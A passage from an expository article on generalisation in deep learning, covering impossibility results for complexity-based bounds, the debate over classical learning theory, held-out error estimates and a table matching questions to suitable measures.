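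Averages over thousands of networks can hide a measure's serious failures. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that a measure should predict the effect of a change in every group of experiments, for example at every width and training set size. None of the measures they tested did so reliably. A measure that ranks networks well on one data set may therefore do badly when the architecture or training method changes.

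Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound calculated from the training set and the learned function alone can be close to the test error for every learning method and every source. As in Bartlett and Long's argument about noisy regression, two very different sources can produce the same training set and learned function, and therefore the same bound. In one, all labels follow the learned function, while in the other, the labels outside the training set are random. Bounds that also use knowledge of the learning method have a similar limit if the method learns some sources well.

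These theorems allow bounds that work well on the data sources we care about, but they make it unlikely that a better complexity formula will succeed without some assumption about them.

### The dispute over classical theory

Researchers disagree about what remains of the classical programme, which tried to explain test error by the complexity of a function class. Mikhail Belkin, who helped describe double descent, said in a 2019 talk that no uniform bounds were tight enough to explain why functions that fit noisy data predict well, and that there was "no reason they should exist". Others think the programme is over. They argue that the random-label experiments ruled out explanations based on the architecture alone, and that Nagarajan and Kolter's results ruled out the norm-based bounds proposed in response.

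In 2025, Andrew Gordon Wilson defended long-standing theory, arguing that overparameterisation, double descent and harmless overfitting are neither mysterious nor special to neural networks. A model can allow a huge range of functions and still have a soft preference for simple ones. For example, if we fit a polynomial of very high degree and penalise the higher powers more strongly, it uses them only when the data require it. Description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds express this preference mathematically, and both existed long before the random-label experiments.

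The two sides partly disagree about what counts as classical theory. The failures of VC-dimension and spectral-norm bounds do not refute a bound that assigns each function its own complexity penalty. The non-vacuous bounds for language models also directly support Wilson's position. But those bounds take as given that a trained model is compressible. They do not explain why gradient descent finds a compressible function among the many that fit the data, which a full explanation would have to do.

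In an April 2026 paper, James Simon and colleagues expect the answer to come from a theory of training dynamics, which follows how the weights and the learned function change step by step. Such a theory could in principle predict which function training finds, so it would not need to cover every function in a class. Sceptics object that much of this work only describes average behaviour in simplified models, which is a more modest goal than guaranteeing the test error of a real network. A theory of training and description-length bounds could also support each other. If the theory could predict how compressible the learned function will be, a description-length bound would turn that prediction into a guarantee on test error.

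### Choosing a measure

The best way to find out how well a particular trained network predicts is usually to test it on examples not used in training. With 10,000 such examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the network's error on new data is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. If we use the same examples to choose the best of 1,000 networks, this margin rises only to 2.2 points. For a large network, no bound based on the training data is nearly this tight.

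When labelled examples are scarce, test error can be estimated from unlabelled data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) turns from bounds to such a method, which trains the same architecture twice and counts how often the two networks disagree. The estimate can be very accurate, but it relies on assumptions about how the networks' errors are distributed, so its accuracy is not guaranteed for every data source.

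Other questions call for other measures:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How much data does a class need for the worst possible source? | VC-dimension, or fat-shattering dimension for real-valued outputs |
| Can an architecture of this size represent every function in a family? | VC-dimension |
| How much arbitrary information can training store in a network? | Random labels learned, or bits per parameter |
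| How well will a linear classifier with a large margin predict? | A margin bound that includes the length of the inputs |
| Can we guarantee a large network's test error from its training data? | Description length of a compressed version, or a PAC-Bayes bound for a noisy one |
| Which training settings will give the smallest test error? | Error on held-out examples, with sharpness as a secondary clue |
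| Why does an exact fit to noisy data still predict well? | An analysis of the particular learning method and source |
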